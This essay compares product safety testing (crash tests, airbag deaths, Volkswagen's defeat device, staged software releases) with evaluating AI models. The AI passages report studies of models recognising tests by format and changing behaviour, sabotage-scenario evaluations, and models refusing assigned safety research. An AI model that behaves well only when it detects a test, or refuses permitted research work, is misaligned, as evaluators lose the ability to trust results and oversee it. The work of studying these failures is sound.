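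Adjusting the line cannot correct this, because the test scores contain no information about the trick. The Therac-25 failed in this way when fast typing triggered overdoses.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the worst deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a one-word password secret. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract it, and a few were very effective strings of text that the researchers found by computer search.

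Training reduced the typical error in the forecast for the worst prompt from a factor of about 57 to less than 2. It also made the model far less likely to reveal the password. Ordinary training against leaks reduced that likelihood by about as much, but changed the model's other behaviour much more.

A model can become more predictable and less safe at the same time. In an illustrative run without a safeguard, before training, the forecast chance of a leak on the worst prompt was 35 percent, while the real chance was 93 percent. After training, both were about 98 percent. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this in their main experiments by blocking training changes that would raise a prompt's risk.

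The benefit was also much smaller in a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion. In just three runs, the typical error fell only from a factor of 12 to a factor of 9, partly because the original forecasts were better. The training set also contained the same kind of computer-generated prompts as the final test, although the passwords differed. The experiments therefore show that training can help with a rare kind of failure that developers already know how to produce, but not that it helps with one nobody has found.

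## Testing under harsher conditions than use

The forecasts for language models start from ordinary queries and extrapolate to worse ones. Engineers often do the reverse, testing a product under a heavier load than it will usually bear and inferring that it will survive lighter ones. If a shelf holds 200 kilograms, it should hold 20, and engineers can infer this without observing thousands of shelves in people's homes.

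The inference holds only if harm never falls as the load grows and the test covers the ways loads are applied in real use. A shelf that holds 200 kilograms spread evenly may still tip over if someone puts 20 kilograms on its front edge.

Suppose engineers load 300 shelves with 200 kilograms each and none collapses. The rule of three puts the chance of a collapse at that load at 1 percent at most. If both conditions hold, the same limit applies to every lighter load. If one use in 1,000 exceeds 200 kilograms, the chance of a collapse in any given use is at most 1.1 percent, even if every heavier load brings the shelf down. The true figure is probably far lower because most loads are light, but the engineers can't tell from the test how much lower unless they know how quickly the risk falls with the load.

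### How a crash test works

In the frontal test that IIHS introduced in 1995, a car hits a deformable barrier at 40 mph, with the barrier overlapping 40 percent of the car's width on the driver's side. Kinetic energy increases with the square of speed, so the car has 78 percent more energy at 40 mph than at 30 mph. The car's structure has to absorb that energy, so a small increase in test speed makes the test much harder.

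The people inside also have to stop. Their average deceleration is v²/2d, where d is their stopping distance. Someone who stops from 30 mph over 60 centimetres experiences about 15 times the force of gravity, or about 150 times if they stop over 6 centimetres against a steering wheel. Seat belts, airbags and a crumpling front end lengthen the stopping distance.

Sensors in a crash test dummy record the forces on parts of the body such as the head, chest and legs, and engineers use the readings to estimate injuries. The engineers also measure how far the vehicle's structure intrudes into the passenger compartment. IIHS combines these results into a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

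Researchers can learn almost nothing about a failure rate from one crash, but the readings show how close the dummy came to a serious injury. The rating is therefore a surrogate measure that researchers have to check against real deaths.

### Whether ratings predict deaths

Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, made this check for the 40 mph frontal test, using federal records of fatal crashes. The most direct comparison used head-on crashes between two rated vehicles of similar type, because both drivers were in the same crash. After adjusting for vehicle weight and the drivers' age and gender, Farmer estimated that the odds of dying were 74 percent lower in a vehicle rated good than in one rated poor (confidence limits 28 and 91 percent). IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004) reported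 that the risk was about 45 percent lower in vehicles with either of the two middle ratings than in the poor ones they hit.

The relationship was weaker in crashes less like the test. In a broader comparison of two-vehicle crashes, the reduction was 34 percent and not statistically significant. Across all crash types, vehicles with middling ratings didn't always have death rates between those of vehicles rated good and poor.

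In the IIHS side test, a 1,500-kilogram barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup hits the driver's side at 31 mph. The dummies in the driver's seat and the seat behind it represent small women. Teoh and Lund's *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* compared the results with real left-side crashes from 2000 to 2009. It included only vehicles with standard side airbags for the head and torso, so the mere presence of those airbags could not explain the differences.

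| Rating for driver protection | Driver deaths | Drivers in left-side crashes | Deaths per 100,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 163,657 | 92 |
| Acceptable | 44 | 32,390 | 136 |
| Marginal | 99 | 52,072 | 190 |
| Poor | 64 | 18,433 | 347 |

After adjusting for the driver's age and gender and the vehicle's type and weight, Teoh and Lund found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 70 percent less likely to die than drivers of those rated poor. Structural strength predicted deaths better than the dummy's readings did. Mueller, an IIHS engineer, reports that a later analysis of crashes up to 2016 found a strong link between the measurements themselves and the risk of death, so the amount of intrusion mattered as well as the rating it earned.

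People who buy safer cars may also drive more carefully. Vehicles rated good in the side test also had 65 percent fewer deaths per registered vehicle in rear crashes, even though the test doesn't simulate a rear impact. Teoh and Lund attribute this mainly to stronger passenger compartments, which help in many kinds of crash. That is plausible, but the rear-crash figure isn't adjusted for drivers or for equipment such as stability control. The 70 percent figure is more reliable because it is based on deaths per crash and partly adjusted for who was driving.

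A newer result looks much weaker. In 2012 IIHS added a small overlap test, in which only 25 percent of the car's width hits a rigid barrier, again at 40 mph. The test imitates a car's front corner hitting a tree, a pole or another vehicle, an impact that often misses the main energy-absorbing beams. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12 percent less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of vehicles rated poor.

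The low figure is partly due to the data. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the researchers had to include all frontal crashes. An earlier IIHS study found that small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings in the older test. If the new rating affects only that quarter, a 12 percent reduction overall means a reduction of about 48 percent in the crashes the test imitates.

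European ratings show a similar but smaller effect. Tingvall (2002) found that in collisions between cars, those with three or four Euro NCAP stars were about 30 percent safer for severe and fatal injuries than those with two stars or no rating. Minor injuries did not differ significantly, and the ratings may be less reliable for individual models. In later comparisons, five-star cars had a 10 percent lower risk of injury than two-star cars, and a 23 percent lower risk of serious or fatal injury. But among 1,259 casualties in crashes most like the tests, better scores had no significant effect on death or serious injury, though the intervals were wide enough to include a substantial benefit.

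There is good evidence that severe tests predict severe harm, especially in crashes that resemble the test. The European results suggest that a car's performance in severe tests predicts minor injuries less well. Designing early airbags for severe crashes made some minor crashes deadly.

### Airbags that killed children

In the early 1980s fewer than 15 percent of Americans wore seat belts, so regulators wanted airbags to protect people who weren't belted. Manufacturers had to show that their cars could pass a 30 mph crash test into a rigid barrier with unbelted dummies in the front seats.

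According to Kahane (2006), *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, an unbelted adult in such a crash begins to leave the seat after about 50 milliseconds. By then the bag must be full, with enough gas to cushion a large person's chest. It therefore has to burst through its cover at high pressure, which endangers anyone within two or three inches of the cover.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) describes two ways an airbag injures people. In the "punch-out" effect, the cover hits them as the bag breaks out. In the "membrane" effect, the bag wraps around them and then snaps into its full shape. Babies in rear-facing seats were always close to the passenger airbag. Older children, often unbelted, slid towards it when the driver braked, and short drivers tended to sit close to the steering wheel.

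By January 2009, NHTSA had confirmed 296 deaths from airbags in crashes that the victims would probably have survived otherwise. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. Several babies died in crashes that changed the car's speed by 10 mph or less. NHTSA also estimated that airbags had saved 28,244 lives, counting only drivers and front passengers aged 13 and over.

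Early airbags did more harm than good for young children. In vehicles with the original passenger airbags, Kahane attributes 42 percent of frontal-crash deaths among front-seat passengers aged 12 or under to airbags in low-to-moderate-speed crashes. For drivers, the share was 0.27 percent. Someone who looked only at total deaths would have judged airbags a large success.

Neither condition for a severe test held. For an average man sitting normally, harm rises with the speed of the crash, but for a baby a few inches from an early airbag, it jumped at the speed that set off the bag, and a slightly milder crash might have done no harm. The tests also left out the people most at risk, because the rule covered every speed up to 30 mph but only with dummies the size of an average man. Slower tests with the same dummies would have missed the problem too.

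Laboratory simulations in the 1970s showed that an airbag could injure a child close to it, but in 1980 NHTSA still expected airbags to protect small children on balance. In 1991 it warned parents about rear-facing child seats in front of airbags. By the end of 1995 it knew of 30 people killed by airbags, 13 of them children.

### An easier test and a safer airbag

The first remedy was to make the test easier. From March 1997, manufacturers could replace the unbelted barrier crash with a sled test, also at 30 mph, that slowed the dummies more gradually. This let manufacturers make the airbags less forceful, for example by using less gas. By the start of the 1999 model year, about 99 percent of new vehicles used the sled option. Peak pressure fell by an average of 13 percent in both driver and passenger airbags.

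NHTSA had expected the change to prevent 44 percent of airbag deaths among children aged 1 to 12. It also estimated that deaths among unbelted adult passengers might rise by as much as 16 percent. Kahane found that from 1998 to 2003, airbags killed 75 children in vehicles certified under the old test and 15 in vehicles certified with the sled, although the sled-certified vehicles had slightly more total time on the road. The rate per vehicle was 83 percent lower, a much better result than NHTSA had expected. The risk of death for drivers in frontal crashes was unchanged, with a 95 percent interval from a 5 percent reduction to a 4 percent increase.

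The sled test was a temporary measure. In 2000 NHTSA adopted a wider set of tests, which it phased in from 2003. *Evaluation of the Certified-Advanced Air Bags* (Greenwell, 2013) lists the additions, which include dummies representing small women and children aged 1, 3 and 6, and tests for occupants too close to the airbag. Most manufacturers chose sensors that switch off the passenger airbag for a child. Greenwell found no evidence that these airbags increased deaths among people in the front seats.

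Parents also changed where their children sat. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, in crash data from three states, the share of child passengers aged 3 or under who rode in front fell from 26 percent in 1995 to 8 percent in 2001. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had confirmed no child airbag deaths in vehicles of model year 2004 or later.

### The untested passenger side

IIHS at first ran its small overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver. Thirteen manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

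In 2016 IIHS repeated the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all of them rated good on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results:

| Vehicle | Passenger-side result |
|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good |
| Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor |

The RAV4's structure intruded up to 13 inches further on the passenger side than on the driver's side, and its door opened. The Rogue's intruded up to 10 inches further, and the pillar holding the door hinges tore off. Both had visible differences between the two sides under their bumper covers. The Forester and CX-5 were also weaker on the passenger side, but an inspector could not have found this by looking, because the two sides looked the same. The manufacturers had probably used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's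 side.

Some lower ratings did not reflect a weaker structure. The Encore was equally strong on both sides, but the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags. Mueller and Nolan (2016) noted in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* that such tests may need to assess the driver as well as the passenger. The structural differences for the Tucson and CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between tests.

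IIHS also repeated its older 40 percent overlap test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and CR-V, and both did well. Countries where people drive on the left run a similar test on that side of the car, so manufacturers that sell worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. Two cars are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the weakness came more from the incentives the test created than from any difficulty in building a symmetrical car.

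IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to improve the driver's side first if that meant they could fix more models quickly, but some were slow to improve the passenger side. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reports that Ford reinforced only the driver's side of the Escape for the 2017 model year, and that the car then earned a poor rating on the passenger side.

IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in October 2017 and required a good or acceptable rating for its top 2018 award. Ten of the 13 midsize cars in the first group earned a good rating, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). None of the 13 had a structure rated marginal or poor, though five had inconsistent airbag protection. By 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

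### When manufacturers know the test

When manufacturers design for a published, fixed test, a good result becomes weaker evidence about anything the test doesn't measure. Before 2012, car manufacturers had no small overlap rating to earn, so they had less reason to strengthen only one front corner, and a strong left side would have been reasonable evidence of a strong right side. Once they designed for the test, a strong left side was weaker evidence about the right. This can happen without cheating, and even if the product can't detect that it is being tested.

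A published test can also stop distinguishing between products. When the small overlap programme began, about 10 percent of vehicles earned a good rating and 40 percent a poor one. Now that nearly all earn a good rating, it hardly helps a buyer choose. OpenAI's difficult prompts about extremist content also failed to distinguish between models, because none of the models gave a bad answer.

As cars improve in the tested crashes, other crashes account for a larger share of the remaining injuries. Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes* describes an IIHS study of a sample of real frontal crashes, where only 6 percent of the occupants had been in full-width impacts like those in the US government's test. The share would probably have been higher two or three decades earlier. Cars still need to pass that test, because the old injuries could return if a manufacturer stopped designing for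 it, but improving the score further may prevent few deaths.

An assessor can look for such gaps by changing the test after the design is final. For a car, the new test could hit the other side, use a smaller dummy or run at a lower speed. The changes don't have to make the test harder, as the airbag deaths show. A few can be enough, since IIHS found the weak passenger sides with only seven small overlap crashes. If the results are still good after the changes, the published score probably reflects a generally sound design.

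Regulators could publish the main test and keep a few variations unannounced. Manufacturers would still know what to improve, and results on the variations would show whether the improvements extend beyond the published test. Keeping every test secret would remove much of the pressure that led manufacturers to improve 97 vehicles.

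## Products that behave differently when tested

A car designed for a published crash test still crumples the same way when nobody is measuring. But software that controls a product can detect a test and change the product's behaviour until the test ends. Passing more tests of the same kind is then no evidence of how the product behaves outside them.

### A million passes and no information

Suppose an assessor thinks a product is either sound or cue-dependent. A sound product never fails, while a cue-dependent one fails in one use in ten, but only when some sign of real use is present, such as a turning steering wheel. If that sign never appears in the tests, the product will pass every time in either case, so by Bayes' rule the passes don't change the odds. An assessor who starts out believing there is a 5 percent chance that the product is cue-dependent should still believe that after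 a million passes.

Applying the rule of three to those million passes would give an upper bound of three failures per million uses. The assessor's beliefs, however, imply an expected 5,000 failures per million uses, which is 5 percent of one in ten. The rule's arithmetic is correct, but the bound applies only to use that resembles the tests.

Including the cue in more tests greatly reduces the number of tests needed to find a failure. If one test in 100 contained the cue, the cue-dependent product would fail one test in 1,000, and about 3,000 tests would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If every test contained it, 29 tests would be enough.

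### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Regulators usually measure a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, with the wheels turning on rollers while a driver follows a fixed speed profile. The main American city test lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres. The conditions are public so that anyone can repeat the test, but this also makes the test easy to recognise.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed how Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests, using program files and technical documents that circulate among engine tuners. At each start, the software used its test settings if temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits. It then compared the distance the car had covered with the time since it set off. It stored upper and lower limits on that distance for each of up to seven driving profiles, many of which match official tests. Once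 the car had gone outside the limits of every profile, the software switched to its road settings.

With this design, a car was very unlikely to produce dirty exhaust during a test. The more likely mistake was producing clean exhaust on an ordinary trip that happened to resemble a test, which did the manufacturer no harm.

The road settings could reduce how much exhaust gas the engine drew back in. That increases nitrogen oxides, which are harmful pollutants, but produces less soot to clog the car's filter. According to a legal complaint that Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, and the rules required it to last 120,000.

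Volkswagen's method of detecting emissions tests became more elaborate. Documents from 2005 and 2006 include no driving profiles, those from 2007 have up to five, and those from 2009 have up to seven. Four program files from December 2014, when California's regulators were already investigating, also check the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers.

Much simpler cues can also separate a test from normal driving. In the early 1990s General Motors sold Cadillacs that ran on a richer fuel mixture, and broke the limit for carbon monoxide, whenever the air conditioning was on. It was off during official tests. Contag and colleagues also found that the Fiat 500X cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, while the European laboratory test lasted about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its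 diesel cars could detect a test, but a timer can have this effect without detecting one.

### Three diesel cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. The award was about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them over five routes in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Two of the three cars were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

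| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | On the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a nitrogen oxide trap | 0.5 times the limit | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 0.4 times | 5 to 20 times |
| Third car | Not measured | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on hilly rural roads |

Ordinary differences between road and laboratory could hardly explain the first two rows. The road tests started with warm engines, which normally emit less than the cold engine at the start of the laboratory test, and the third car mostly met the limit on the same routes. But the third car exceeded the limit tenfold in the hills, so a high reading on the road doesn't prove that a car's software recognises the test. A low reading can also mislead, because the Volkswagen with urea injection met the limit on flat stretches of the long drive, at a steady 120 kilometres an hour.

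The measurements therefore showed a discrepancy but not its cause. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted its cars had a second set of engine settings meant only for certification tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a total of about 590,000 cars, some of which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

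Within days of the Volkswagen emissions scandal becoming public in 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would screen cars for software that detects emissions tests. It would also stop relying only on laboratory tests, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015). The European Union added road tests with portable instruments to its approval process in 2017. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* argues that regulators also need enforcement tests outside the approval procedure. A standard road test would be harder for software to recognise than a laboratory test, but manufacturers would still know its rules.

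### Whether an AI model can tell

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their software to recognize a test, but a language model may learn to do so from its training data without anyone intending it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that reliable testing before release has become harder.

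A model with evaluation awareness might recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. An assessor therefore needs separate evidence on whether the model recognises tests, whether it mentions them, and whether its behaviour changes.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested four models that newer ones have since overtaken. Each model worked as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another model simulated the users and the software tools' responses. For comparison, the researchers used records of their colleagues' real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and ran the same everyday tasks through the simulator. This let them separate whether a model suspected a test because the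 setting was unrealistic or because the task was unusual.

The simulated setting was fairly convincing. Three Claude models compared pairs of transcripts from everyday work, one simulated and one real. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 identified the simulated one 62 percent of the time, and the other two models did worse than chance. All three were much better at identifying the sabotage scenarios, often because the work in them was more sensitive than anything in the real records.

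An unusual task doesn't necessarily make a test unrepresentative. If a model would be just as likely to treat the task as a test when it came up in real use, its behaviour in the test is still representative. But nobody has records of models doing such tasks in real use, so the assessor can't check whether this is so.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 openly available models, all far smaller than the leading ones, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen test conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 50 percent. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best reached 71 percent, compared with 82 percent for people in earlier research. Training a model to follow instructions added 5 to 17 percentage points, and making it ten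 times as large added about 7.

Much of the models' ability to tell tests from real use came from recognising format. When the researchers formatted real requests as benchmark questions and gave test questions a casual format, the best score was 62 percent, and several of the better models fell to about chance. This result is relevant to what models understand, but it is less reassuring for an assessor, because a model can still identify tests by a format that appears only in them. Volkswagen's software also recognised tests only by their outward form. Larger models can also tell tests from real use, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.2 and its usual safety tests.

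### Whether it says so

Developers often look for remarks about testing in a model's answers or written reasoning. In the British scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5 percent of cases without written reasoning and 36.3 percent with it. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 and 17.1 percent. But when the researchers asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better at recognising some of the tests. Counting only spontaneous remarks would have made it seem less aware of testing than Sonnet 4.5.

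GPT-5 made no such remarks, but this is weak evidence because Souly and colleagues couldn't read its reasoning, and the model writes little while using tools.

The result also depends on how researchers count. The simulator could rewind a conversation and try another approach if the model voiced suspicion, so counting only the final attempts would leave out many of the suspicious ones. The 12.7 to 36.3 percent figures therefore need a stated counting rule before they are compared with another laboratory's. Voicing suspicion also doesn't prove that the model believed it was in a test, because models often mentioned the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the work were real.

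### Whether its behaviour changes

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers checked a sample and judged them all false alarms. But Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused the safety research, which left fewer chances to see what they would do if they accepted it. The researchers also didn't test whether recognising a test changed the models' behaviour, and they acknowledge that a model might sabotage work only when confident it wouldn't be caught.

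Measuring such a change requires keeping the request the same and varying only the signs of a test. Nayan and colleagues did this with 200 harmful requests and 35 models:

| Added to the request | Average share of requests the models complied with |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0 percent |
| A statement that the situation is real | 12.2 percent |
| A statement that a grader will assess the answer | 13.2 percent |

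The "real" statement produced slightly fewer harmful answers than the "grader" one, whereas we would expect it to produce more if the models had behaved well only for an examiner. These models may have become more careful whenever something suggested that the answer mattered. The averages also hide a lot of variation, since only 21 of 140 comparisons for individual models and wordings were statistically significant.

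One 8-billion-parameter model refused outright in 16.5 percent of cases when the situation was described as real, but in 10.7 percent when it was described as hypothetical. It didn't comply noticeably more often in the hypothetical cases; it mostly gave more ambiguous answers instead. Another model's compliance with harmful requests rose by 30 percentage points when the situation was described as hypothetical.

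Nayan and colleagues then altered a model's internal activity directly, along the direction that separates tests from real use. Shifting it towards "real use" lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and shifting it towards "test" raised the rate by the same amount. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. This is good evidence that the internal signal influences that model's behaviour, but in the opposite direction from Volkswagen's software, which made cars pollute less during tests.

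The researchers warn that benchmarks overstate how safely models behave in deployment. Their results show that signs of a test can change how these models behave, but the change doesn't consistently make test results look too good. Models that were better at recognising tests tended to be less affected by the wording of harmful requests (a correlation of −0.79), so a recognition score would have been a poor guide to which models behave differently. The models were small, and the results may not carry over to leading ones.

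### The limits of judging by outputs

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) generalises the two-product example. Suppose a sign of real use appears in half of all real conversations but never in tests. An unsafe model gives harmful replies 20 percentage points more often when the sign appears, so its overall rate in real use is 10 points higher than that of a safe model that doesn't respond to the sign. Both models produce the same test results, so the assessor has to give the same estimate for both. The best estimate is halfway between the two rates, which is five points off for either model.

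Srivastava's theorem covers tests that sometimes include the sign. Let ε be the share of tests that contain it, δ the share of real uses that do, L the increase in harm, and m the number of tests. For at least one of the two models, the average error of any estimate is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

In the example, δL is 10 points. If ε is zero, the last factor is always 1, so the minimum error stays at 2.5 points however many tests the assessor runs. (This is half the minimum from the direct argument, because the proof is looser.) If one test in 1,000 contains the sign, the minimum falls to 0.9 points after 1,000 tests and 0.1 after 3,000.

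An assessor can also choose each question based on the earlier answers. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help find a trigger scattered unpredictably over all possible inputs. But on average, such a trigger is as rare in real use as in tests, so the error this result guarantees is tiny. To make the trigger common in use and still practically impossible to find, Srivastava has to assume that whoever runs the deployment holds a secret, such as a cryptographic key.

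The main theorem also assumes that the unsafe model's outputs match a safe model's exactly whenever the sign is absent, and that the assessor sees neither real use nor the model's inner workings. Volkswagen's cars came close to meeting these assumptions while regulators tested them only in the laboratory. The language models in these studies meet them less well. They recognised tests imperfectly and sometimes remarked on them, so a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would probably behave badly in some tests too. Srivastava says that the bounds describe worst cases and don't imply that typical models work this way. Models could come closer to meeting the assumptions as they get better at recognising tests.

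### Getting evidence the cue cannot spoil

The most direct remedy is to build tests from real use, as OpenAI did when it replayed real conversations, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. An assessor can then measure how well the model distinguishes tests from real use, but a result near chance is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model can pick the test out of a pair 62 percent of the time, and its behaviour can draw on the same clues, its failure rate in use could be up to 24 percentage points higher than in the tests (2 × 62 − 100). To keep that gap below one point, the model must pick correctly no more than 50.5 percent of the time, and measuring a rate to within half a point takes about 38,000 comparisons. These gaps are worst cases, since a model would have to act on every clue it had to reach them.

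Inspecting the product's inner workings can reveal a cue that no test included. Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search Volkswagen's engine software for comparisons of time and distance, and it flagged potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 program files. They estimate that this was at least 100 times faster than testing on rollers. But they knew what to look for, and the program would have missed Fiat's timer.

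A language model has no labelled block of code to find, but researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on its internal activity. In nearly all of Nayan and colleagues' models, probes distinguished tests from real use better than the models' own answers did. In one model, rewording the questions cut the accuracy of its answers from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, yet the probe remained almost perfect. A probe can therefore detect recognition that doesn't show in a model's answers. To show that this recognition affects the model's behaviour, researchers need a further experiment, such as altering the signal and observing what the model does. Srivastava gives a formula for how many samples an assessor would need to estimate risk with a probe, but it is unreliable because its correction for the probe's mistakes fails when the trigger is rare.

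Measuring a product in service avoids the problem of having to imitate real use. It works best with instruments that don't depend on the product's own diagnostics. Thompson and colleagues checked all three cars' computers for fault codes before the road tests and found none. The drawback is delay. The first affected Volkswagens were 2009 models, and the road results came out in May 2014.

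## Releasing in stages and watching for harm

Evidence from real use often comes late, as it did with Volkswagen. By then, a product released to everyone at once may have harmed many people. A staged release limits that harm by starting with a small group.

Drug developers expand their trials in stages, from a few dozen volunteers to several thousand patients. Software companies also release in stages, and often call the first small group of users a canary, after the birds miners carried to warn them of gas. These companies may wait only hours or days before the next stage, whereas a drug trial can take years.

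Suppose a company is updating its customers' million computers, and the update makes one in 10,000 fail. If the company updates them all at once, it should expect 100 failures. If it updates 1 percent of them, then 10 percent, then all of them, and stops after any stage with a failure, it should expect about four. The first 10,000 computers have one failure on average. There is a 37 percent chance that they have none, in which case the company updates the next 90,000, which have nine failures on average.

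### What a stage can see

The chance that a harm appears at all depends on the size of the stage and on how often the harm strikes:

| People in the stage | Harm strikes 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | Almost certain | 95 percent | 26 percent |
| 30,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain | 95 percent |

Many drugs reach the market with less evidence than in the middle row. According to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

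The table also assumes that a harm will appear before the stage ends, and that someone will notice it and connect it with the product. A clean stage is good evidence only if this is true and the risk to each user doesn't grow as more people use the product. The company should also be able to undo the harm, because stopping a release protects only the people who haven't yet received the product.

### CrowdStrike's update

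CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and loads early when a computer starts. On July 19, 2024, the company sent its customers a file with new rules for detecting attacks, and computers that received it crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that these rules could refer to 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20. One of the new rules needed the 21st, so the program tried to read a value that wasn't there, which crashed Windows.

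CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because all the rules in its 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to look up the value. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there, so their success didn't show whether a rule that used the field would work. Another program checked the new file before release, but it was designed on the assumption that all 21 inputs would be available.

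A staged release would almost certainly have caught this fault. A handful of computers would have been enough to reveal it, because the crash was obvious and came soon enough after the file arrived to suggest that the update was the cause. CrowdStrike tested new versions of its program at length, but it treated the rules as data and sent them out quickly to protect customers against new attacks. The need for speed is a good reason to keep the stages short, but hardly a reason to skip them.

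Stopping the update could not restart the computers that had already crashed. On July 29, ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were online again. The company now sends new rules to canary machines first and then to larger and larger groups, waiting after each step, and lets customers choose when to receive the rules.

### Google's unused code

Google released new code in stages and still had a worldwide outage. In May 2025 it added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. The code went out region by region without trouble. But it ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so the staged release never tested it.

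On June 12 someone added a policy with unintended blank fields. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds because quotas apply worldwide. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed everywhere. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty code within 40, using an emergency switch they had built in beforehand.

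Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on, and one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. The outage also took down Google's status page, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers found the failure harder to detect because they ran their monitoring on the same cloud.

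Google says it would have caught the fault in staging if it had put the new feature behind a flag, a setting that turns code on for a few projects at a time. That seems likely, but only if one of those projects had received a policy with blank fields. At both CrowdStrike and Google, the code had gone through a slow and careful process, but then a data file reached everyone at once. An assessor should therefore ask how often the changed code ran in each stage, and whether data that can trigger it also spreads in stages.

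### Waymo in the dark

Some failures appear only when many units are in use. On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that cars froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over.

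Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. Such a system can work well for years and then fail as the fleet grows. Suppose 20 staff each need one minute to answer a request, and every car drives for ten minutes between requests. With 100 cars, the staff receive about ten requests a minute and can easily keep up. They reach their limit at about 200 cars. With 1,000 cars, they can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 50 minutes on average. It drives for ten of those minutes and blocks the road for the other 40.

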